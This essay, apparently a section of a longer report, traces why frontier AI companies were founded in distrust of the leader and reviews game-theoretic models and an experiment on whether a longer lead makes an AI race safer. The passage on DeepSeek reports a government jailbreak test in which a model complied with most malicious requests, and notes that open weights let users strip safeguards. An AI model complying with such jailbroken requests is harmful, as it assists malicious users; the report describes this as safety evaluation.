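Several frontier AI companies exist because their founders didn't trust whoever was ahead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI to counter Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to pursue their own approach, and Musk later started xAI to counter both OpenAI and Google. This is the best evidence that a leading developer prompts others to enter, though the founders mostly complained that the leader had too much power or wasn't safe enough. Chinese developers entered for other reasons, and some well-funded start-ups gave up because they couldn't afford to continue.

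### OpenAI's answer to Google

In 2015 the leading AI developer was Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before. DeepMind's founders took the dangers of advanced AI seriously and had asked for an ethics board as part of the sale, so Google could fairly claim to be a safe leader by the standards of the time. That didn't reassure Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In May he wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence that became public mainly through Musk's lawsuit. In 2026 Anthropic made much the same argument for itself, but about less careful developers rather than Google.

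Musk was more worried about who would control AI than about how carefully DeepMind tested it. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and objected to its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A month later Greg Brockman, another founder, suggested that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. By that reasoning, a single leader is dangerous however careful it is, so Google probably could not have kept these founders out by taking more precautions.

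DeepMind may also have tried to keep OpenAI out by hiring away its staff. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the project. OpenAI responded by raising its founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asking staff to promise to ignore other offers. If the rumour was true, DeepMind made entry about $100,000 a person more expensive but didn't prevent it. One founding researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. A leading developer will find it hard to lure people away from a rival with money if those people think the leader is dangerous.

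OpenAI's early precautions were mostly plans. Altman wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". A November 2015 email that OpenAI has published describes bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders also planned to give away their research. When someone warned Musk that this could make the world more dangerous, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment until then.

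OpenAI hired Sutskever from Google. It also used the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google published in 2017. Arbel and Tokson give this as an example of a leader's published work helping a small laboratory overtake the leader. Some of OpenAI's computing power came from Microsoft, another of Google's competitors, which in September 2016 offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. A leader's commercial rivals may subsidise a newcomer even if the leader does everything it can to discourage one.

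### Anthropic's departure from OpenAI

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, now explains the decision in general terms. He thought the risk of disaster from building AI depends on what its builders choose to do, so people were wrong to treat it as fixed. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied leaving over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and said that it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

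They took a lot of knowledge with them. According to Ngo's *What just happened?*, Amodei had led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics chips, partly, as Ngo understands it, to increase OpenAI's lead over China. OpenAI had paid for this experience but couldn't stop Amodei from using it elsewhere. He also released the scaling laws paper before leaving, which Ngo thinks did a lot to convince academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible.

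Anthropic does not appear to have been a dangerous entrant when it arrived. It initially kept its first competitive model off the market, whereas OpenAI released ChatGPT. But its intentions are disputed. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays a critic's claim that the company's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. By 2023, according to TechCrunch, Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. That pitch implies that Anthropic meant to lead, and it gives other investors a reason to back a competitor before it is too late to catch up.

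### Musk's third option

Musk registered an AI company called X.AI on March 9, 2023, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Later that month, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems.

In April Musk said that an AI that wanted to understand humanity would be less likely to destroy it. He complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct and had become a for-profit company allied with Microsoft. TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that he also accused Google's co-founder Larry Page of not taking AI safety seriously. Musk admitted he was starting late but said he would try to create "a third option".

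When xAI launched in July 2023, most of its 12 early staff, counting Musk, had worked at Google or DeepMind (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*). Another, Kyle Kosic, came from OpenAI and said the biggest danger of AI was "monopolization by a couple of entities". OpenAI's founders had said something very similar about Google eight years earlier.

xAI has not been more careful than the companies it criticised. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety, giving Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI a D. The institute relied heavily on what companies disclose, so a secretive company could score worse than it deserves. But that month xAI released Grok 4 without the customary safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. xAI is the clearest example of a developer that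 gave safety as a reason to enter and then took weaker precautions than the leaders.

### More departures from the leading laboratories

Sutskever voted to remove Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, regretted it within days, and left in May 2024. The next month he and two colleagues founded Safe Superintelligence. In their founding statement, they promised that the company would have a single product and be protected from short-term commercial pressure. They didn't mention OpenAI, but the plan clearly contrasted with its business of selling chatbots. They planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead".

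Investors valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing to sell. A senior researcher's reputation was apparently enough to raise billions, so the market leader's dominance was not much of a barrier. Holding back products until the end avoids the risks of releasing them, but it gives outsiders very little evidence for checking the company's precautions.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. The company objected that knowledge of how to train frontier systems was concentrated in a few laboratories, and promised to publish more of its own. Leading developers can also rehire people who left, as OpenAI did in January 2026 with two of Murati's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz.

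Other recent founders had different reasons. Reflection AI, led by former DeepMind researchers, raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build American open-weight models that could compete with Chinese ones. Yann LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs because he thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, so a developer's larger lead in them wouldn't discourage him.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

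Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 after making his money running a hedge fund, High-Flyer. The fund had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before the United States restricted their export in 2022. In interviews with the Chinese publication 36Kr, he said he was curious about general intelligence and wanted Chinese companies to do original research instead of always applying other people's. He also said his problem was the ban on chip exports, not money.

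Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had done research with Google and Meta before starting the company in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT came out. That timing fits the claim that a leader's success brings others in. DeepSeek fits it less well, because its founder, Liang, had bought many of his chips before ChatGPT's release. Neither founder's reasons had much to do with how careful OpenAI or Anthropic was.

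Their precautions do look weaker. DeepSeek got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 safety grades. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to get round a model's refusals. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The testers work for a government that wants American AI to win, but bias alone is unlikely to account for a gap that large. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so users can remove their safeguards.

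### Learning from the leader's models

Both companies could read published research and distil American models. If a model's answers include worked reasoning, a follower that trains on them can pick up methods that the leader found through expensive trial and error. The follower still needs a reasonably good model to start with, and copying is better for catching up than for overtaking.

Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the roughly 16 million exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If each exchange cost 3 cents, all of them together would have cost about $480,000, which is tiny compared with the cost of developing a frontier model.

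It is harder to say how much this helped. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so distilling Claude probably doesn't explain much of its success. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes, which suggests that it learned from OpenAI's models too. But the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote, and a model could pick up some of this behavior from it by accident. Anthropic also used its report to argue for stricter chip controls, so it had a reason to make distillation look important.

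American companies also distil other companies' models. Musk admitted on the witness stand in April 2026 that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). TechRound quotes him as saying that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. Musk therefore used OpenAI's technology to help build the alternative to OpenAI that he wanted.

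Leaders could reduce distillation by checking customers' identities, limiting suspicious accounts and hiding their models' reasoning. These measures annoy honest customers and mostly slow copying rather than stop it.

### The companies that gave up

Some developers have left frontier AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, helped start Inflection AI in 2022, and the company raised $1.3 billion in 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly to license Inflection's models. Three months later Amazon hired the chief executive of Adept and much of its team. Adept said that to continue building its own general models, it would have had to focus heavily on raising money.

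This is decent evidence of crowding out. Both companies had well-known founders and hundreds of millions of dollars, and still decided they couldn't keep up on their own. But OpenAI, the leading developer at the time, took over neither. The buyers were giant technology companies with other income, and they wanted their staff to help build more AI. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division, which announced its own superintelligence team in November 2025. The field lost two independent developers but kept most of their researchers.

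Inflection also wasn't obviously one of the reckless developers. It had signed the voluntary safety commitments that the White House arranged in July 2023, while xAI, which had just launched, had not. A funding shortage forces out developers that lack money, whether or not they are reckless, and Musk did not lack money.

Suppose there are five entrants, two careful ones that each bring a 2% risk and three reckless ones that each bring 5%. Their combined risk is 17.7%. If the two careful ones run out of money, it falls to 14.3%, but if two of the reckless ones do, it falls to 8.8%. Crowding out entrants therefore helps a little even when the careful ones fail, provided their former staff don't make some other developer more dangerous.

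### What it costs to enter now

Competing at the frontier costs far more now than it did when Inflection left. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended share prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September.

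Even Anthropic has trouble getting enough computing power. It lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, mainly because it had to buy some computing under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. A newcomer without the credit to sign long contracts would probably have to buy most of its computing that way. It would also face falling prices for AI services. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million.

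This barrier isn't very high for someone with enough money, though. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 study of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It belongs to SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. xAI started late, but in three years it had built more computing power on one site than any of the developers it set out to challenge.

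China's developers face a tighter limit on computing power. Epoch estimated that Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. That comparison covers only two sites, but it suggests that a Chinese company would struggle to train models on the same scale at home. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

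Many have therefore rented Nvidia chips in other countries. Under a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need licences for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely. The average age of its newest model would then rise from about three months to at least six. The slower schedule alone would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's lag, and weaker training runs could add more.

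Export controls also encourage the alternatives they are meant to prevent. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's newest chips already handle a substantial share of live traffic for one of its models. DeepSeek can therefore save its best chips for training, which is harder than running a model and may still require Nvidia's chips.

### Cheaper copies of yesterday's frontier

Entrants don't have to reach the frontier to be dangerous. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon can still do so after better models come out, and building one to match it gets cheaper each year.

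In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall and much faster than the average. These figures cover the cost of using models, not training them. But if the cost of building a model of a given ability also fell 13-fold a year, one that costs $1 billion today would cost about $77 million in a year and $6 million in two, and no developer's market share could keep newcomers out for long.

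The best open-weight models are still some months behind the leaders. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in the thirteen months to early 2025, but open-weight models were still well behind the leaders in the September 2026 rankings. In hacking, where the leader had tried hard to hold its model back, a Chinese developer came close to matching it in about eight months.

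Anthropic's 2023 prediction that leaders would pull away from their followers therefore looks wrong so far. Anthropic's spending has bought it a place among the top two or three companies, and has probably discouraged many start-ups from trying to join them. But that spending has also paid for discoveries that followers reproduce for much less. If a danger appears at a fixed level of ability, a leader can mostly hope to add months before followers reach that level.

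### How far to believe the founders

Founders have good reason to describe their companies as a response to somebody else's recklessness, because it attracts staff and makes a new competitor seem to serve the public. Musk was frank about the recruiting motive in December 2015, when he was editing OpenAI's founding announcement and wrote to Altman, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent."

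Private messages are better evidence, but they are also written with an audience in mind. When Altman wrote to Musk about Google in May 2015, he was seeking support from a rich man who already feared DeepMind. We can read the exchange only because the two men later went to court and OpenAI published some of the emails in its own defence. OpenAI also says that Musk demanded majority ownership and control in 2017. If so, his objection to concentrated power may have been mainly that other people would have it.

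A founder's later conduct is a useful check on why they entered. Someone who entered mainly for safety should be willing to give something up for it. Anthropic passed that test in 2022 by holding back Claude, whatever one thinks of its conduct since. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a safety report is hard to square with Musk's stated reasons. But people can start out sincere and change when the money arrives, so failing the test doesn't prove that the original motive was false.

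Even if every founder was honest, we wouldn't know what they would have done without a leader to distrust. Altman thought AI was coming anyway, and might have found another reason to build it. Liang would probably have gone ahead without one. The evidence that the leader mattered is stronger for Musk, since he founded or co-founded two companies to oppose whoever was ahead at the time. But he was reacting to Google's power and to changes at OpenAI, so a leader that had shared control more widely might have provoked him less.

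Google and OpenAI were the leaders that gave rise to these companies. All the main entrants here started before Anthropic was ahead, so we can't tell from them whether Anthropic's success is attracting new entrants. Their history does suggest that Anthropic's reputation for safety won't deter everyone. DeepMind had such a reputation in 2015 and OpenAI in 2020, and both times some of the people who took the danger most seriously responded by starting a competitor.

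## Does a longer lead make a race safer?

A developer with a long lead can spend time on safety and still finish first, but its rivals may take more risks to catch up. Economists and AI researchers have built several mathematical models of this trade-off, and in one recent experiment, people played a simple race for money. In most of the models, extra developers make a race more dangerous. The models differ on whether a developer that slows down gets its rivals to slow down too.

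### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

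A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The runner-up can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. It has two options:

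- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, so the runner-up expects s(1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader with safety just below s − Δ, and expect about s − Δ.

Undercutting is worthwhile if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. So the leader stays in front only if its safety is at most Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.4 without being undercut, and at 0.4 the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would undercut it, expecting a payoff of 0.4 from doing so and 0.3 from letting the leader win. With the same e, a lead of 0.4 would allow safety of 0.8, and a lead of 0.5 would allow complete safety.

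A longer lead therefore makes this race safer, but enmity matters just as much. If the leader extends its lead from 0.2 to 0.3 in a way that frightens its rivals and raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4. This is one way to understand Zarkesh's complaint about Anthropic's hawkishness, since a company can pull further ahead without being able to act any more cautiously.

The model leaves out any natural differences in how careful teams are, so the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows. It also leaves out disasters caused by anyone other than the winner. In the earlier formula for total risk, a developer in third place could still cause a catastrophe after another had won, and a long lead does not reduce that risk.

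### More teams, and teams that know more

Adding teams tends to shrink the gap between first and second place. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1). When μ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions. If μ and e are both 0.5 and everyone knows everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

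Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and with many teams in the race the winner is unlikely to be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the paper's formula gives a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five. At μ = 1, where skill matters less, the chance is 56% for two teams and 72% for five.

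What the teams know also changes the danger. These are the results for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Low enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. It is usually most dangerous when they know everyone's, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own. If the model is right, public rankings that show Anthropic and OpenAI almost level would make the race more dangerous.

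### Why three labs race

Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single choice. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) instead asks how long labs would take to get through the most dangerous stretch of development if they were competing, and how long under a common rule. This stretch runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

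Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. It spends 5% on safety research and uses whatever is left to serve customers. A lab that does less capability research reaches each new level of ability later, so safety knowledge has longer to build up first.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives a year before a rival is about 2.5 times as likely as the rival to win it.

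Imagine that one of three labs is deciding whether to take an extra month. Let V be the benefit if all three took it, measured roughly as the percentage by which the chance of avoiding catastrophe would rise. (A V of 1% would turn a 50% chance of survival into about 50.5%.) The lab would reason like this:

1. It does only a third of the industry's research, so delaying alone brings a benefit of only V/3.
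2. Getting its money a month later costs it 0.25%.
3. It also loses about 1.7 percentage points from its one-in-three chance of the prize. The prize is worth three times as much as the rest of the lab, so this costs it 2.5% of everything it expects to have.

The lab therefore takes the month only if V/3 is more than 2.75%, so V must be above about 8.3%. Gan's general formula for this threshold is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%.

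If a rule makes all three labs wait together, they get the whole of V and none of them falls behind. Waiting a month is then worthwhile whenever V is above 0.25%, a threshold 33 times lower than the one for a lab that is racing.

| | Computing spent on capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
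| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

### Keeping out a third lab or drawing in a fourth

These figures allow a rough comparison between the first two views of a safe leader. If a leader keeps a third lab out, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53%. If it draws a fourth lab into a field of three, the chance rises from 75% to 81%. If those were the only two possibilities, the leader would reduce risk on average if its chance of keeping the third lab out were above about one in five.

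Much of that difference, which looks very favourable to deterrence, arises because four labs already put everything except their safety share into capability research and can't go any faster. A leader that drew a third lab into a field of two would add 22 percentage points.

The labs are also identical, so the third is no more reckless than the other two, and keeping it out helps only because it reduces the pressure on them. Gan assumes that, at any given pace, the number of labs doesn't change how dangerous the industry is as a whole. In another version of the model, each lab adds a fixed amount of danger. Adding labs can then slow each one somewhat, but total risk still rises with every lab added, up to the five labs Gan tries.

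Keeping out a truly dangerous entrant would presumably help more than the table suggests, and attracting one would presumably do more harm.

### How long a lead would have to be

In Gan's model, the labs start level, but the formula for the prize also shows how an existing lead would change their incentives. When three labs are level, a lab loses 2.5% for each month of delay because its chance of winning falls. If one lab is on course to arrive a year before the others, the monthly loss is about 2.1% for the leader and 2.3% for each of the others. With a three-year lead, it is about 0.6% for the leader and 1.1% for each of the others.

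So a long enough lead does weaken the incentive to race, for the followers as well as the leader, because both see little chance of a follower winning. But a three-month lead, which is about how long recent models have topped Epoch AI's index, would hardly change the incentives.

The race also slows down if no lab can get ahead. If every lab immediately published its capability findings, each lab's research would advance all of them together, and Gan finds that they would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. But real open-source releases come late, leave out private research, and help foreign rivals. Distillation is an even less complete form of sharing.

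### When one lab slows down alone

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule. The other two respond by cutting theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement the common rule would bring.

Most of that fall comes from the first lab's own restraint rather than from the example it sets. If the other two had carried on at 50%, the chance of catastrophe would still have dropped to about 61%. Their response adds only about 4 percentage points to a reduction of 18.

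A smaller cut by one lab achieves a similar fraction of the risk reduction that a shared limit would. If one lab cuts its research share to 10%, the others cut theirs to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe is 68%. If all three labs were limited to 10%, it would be 52%.

If one lab slows down slightly when all the labs are nearly level, its rivals might not slow down at all. Each rival now has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to be careful. But with several labs still in the race, speeding up further can also become more effective. In Gan's model, the reason to be careful outweighs the reason to speed up only if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where Π is the value of the prize, B is the value of the rest of a lab's business, and N is the number of labs.

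If there are two labs and one slows down, the other always slows too, however small the prize. With three labs, the others slow only if the prize is worth more than three times the rest of the business, and with four, only if it is worth more than eight times. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so the others don't respond to a very small slowdown by one lab. A leader that slows down is therefore most likely to be followed when it has only one serious rival.

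These results bear on Alexander's case against a company stopping alone, but they don't settle it. He worries that a careful company that stops will leave the race to worse ones. In Gan's model, the labs that overtake the restrained lab are exactly as careful as it was, so the model leaves out his main worry.

### What the Accord would do

In Gan's model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from hurrying as before. The accord's audits could reduce risk if they made labs do more safety work, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by going faster.

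If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs would increase capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be about 4%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the chance would fall to 63% if the labs kept to their old speed, but they would speed up, and it would be 66%.

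A drop from 75% to 54% would still be very valuable. It is about as large as the benefit of having two labs instead of three. But nobody knows whether the Accord will produce anything like a fivefold increase in safety research, and Gan doesn't try to measure how well the Accord's audits would work.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The 75% starting point comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and many people would put the danger far lower. Gan also considers a case where three racing labs create a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule then cuts that chance to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The hurdle for a racing lab falls to 1.7%, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

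The prize also explains less of the problem with the 25% starting point. A lab races partly to win and partly because it ignores the harm that its speed does to other labs. Gan removes these two causes one at a time to measure the prize's share of the gap between racing and the common rule. With the 75% starting point, removing the prize first gives a share of 91% and removing it second gives 39%, for an average of 65%. With the 25% starting point, the average is 44%.

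Gan sets κ so that three labs choose to spend half their computing on capability research, which means the model doesn't independently predict that they will race that hard. If the dangerous stretch would take less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ produces that result. Each lab also keeps the same research share throughout, its safety effort is fixed, and its calculations leave out income from customers. The exact percentages deserve little weight. The more informative results are that adding a third lab still raises the pressure on each lab when the danger is lower, and that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all labs.

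### Commitments that others believe

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about one company's restraint. In their model, firms racing to build AGI (AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people) divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift towards speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely.

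According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, competitors should slow down if one firm credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more cautiously. This can leave every firm better off. A government project that puts safety first could also make private firms more careful. Such a project is the closest these models come to adding a deliberately safe developer to the race.

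For the promise to be credible, rivals have to believe that the firm will stay slow even when it would benefit from speeding up. Anthropic moved away from that kind of promise when it dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop. A law or an outside body with power over a company's training runs would be more convincing than a chief executive's essay.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In the earlier two-developer example, by contrast, enough fear of catastrophe made both developers slow down without any agreement. The number of firms helps explain the difference, because a firm that is one of many may think its own withdrawal would barely change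 the danger.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. When the race has fewer firms than that number, they also leave room for more safety work and reduce the risk, but when it has more, they increase it. Anthropic's $141 billion could therefore make a leader safer in a small field and more dangerous in a crowded one.

### A leader that waits to be caught

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the most capable AI stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, but above it there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

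Whether the firms race depends on how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β), and how dangerous it is to race from the safe level, which the effective hazard summarizes.

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up a safe pace together, and racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its behavior.
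- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and keeping to a safe pace are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, the safe pace is still an equilibrium but permanent racing isn't.

In one of the paper's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which puts the firms in the middle case. Both would be better off at the safe pace, but they could get stuck racing.

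The follower always races until it catches up, and the leader slows down to let it. After that, both keep to the safe pace, advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. The leader gives up its whole lead because it expects the race to end when they draw level.

That works only if the follower then stops racing. Otherwise, the leader merely gives up first place. In the example, a leader that slows down while its rival races forever gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. The loss is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make slowing down a mistake.

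A long lead can make the leader less willing to slow down for its rival, because it would have more to give up and longer to wait. If safety knowledge is too far behind the leader's AI, the leader may prefer to keep racing and accept the danger. This reasoning and the history of nuclear arms talks both suggest that close rivals may find restraint easier than a dominant leader and a distant follower do.

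Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that can hide their best models for a while. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, so a longer delay in detection makes a safe pace harder to maintain in the middle range of danger. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, a firm that cheats gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work. They suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

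This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information usually means more danger. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information about a close rival only to decide how many precautions to drop. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to catch a rival breaking an agreement, and the threat of a renewed race helps deter both firms from cheating. AI companies respond to each other repeatedly, so the case for outside evaluators is probably stronger than the case for keeping companies ignorant of each other's progress.

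### Followers who gamble

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower races but doesn't use an especially dangerous method. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly close, it is willing to use the technology before it is safe even while behind, and catching up lowers the shared risk.

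In a simple version with invented numbers, a disaster would do the follower 100 units of harm, losing the race would do it L units, and winning would do it none. If it plays safe, it loses the race. If it gambles, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. The expected harm from gambling is 20 + 0.5L, which is less than L whenever L is above 40. If the follower is further behind and has only a 10% chance of winning by gambling, with the same 20% chance of disaster, gambling is better for it only when L is above about 67.

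A lead can therefore be too short to discourage a hostile rival but long enough to make it desperate. Extending the lead helps once the rival gives up, but the leader may have to get through a dangerous period first. That period will probably last longer if the rival is a government rather than a company.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a risky technology somewhat safer can encourage states to use it when they otherwise wouldn't have, which cancels part or all of the benefit. This resembles the labs' response to better safety research in Gan's model and is close to the dangerous valley that Guest and colleagues describe.

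### What people did in an experiment

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online to play rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player with more steps at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split it.

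A winner who had played Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of suffering a setback and losing everything, depending on the group, and one who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had half that chance.

At the 90% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe over nine rounds would expect about 7 units each, while two who always chose Safe would get 59. But against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would be enough to win, with an expected payoff of about 99 units. So players had a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than their opponent.

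Both predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. They expected less Unsafe play at the 90% maximum than at 60%, but after the first round people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played, but it didn't.

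When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, this raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by a factor of about 1.8 for a player who was level with their opponent and had last played Safe, which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind instead of level would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are reversed, with those who were ahead choosing Unsafe slightly more often. Winners also chose Unsafe more often than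 losers overall, as expected when Unsafe is faster.

The experiment therefore only slightly supports the idea that followers take more risks because they are behind. It better supports the idea that recklessness spreads from one competitor to another, although the researchers warn that these patterns don't prove cause and effect. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, and people might behave differently if their choices could ruin their opponent too, or if they were running a company and had more than a few pounds at stake.

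### Why the models disagree about restraint

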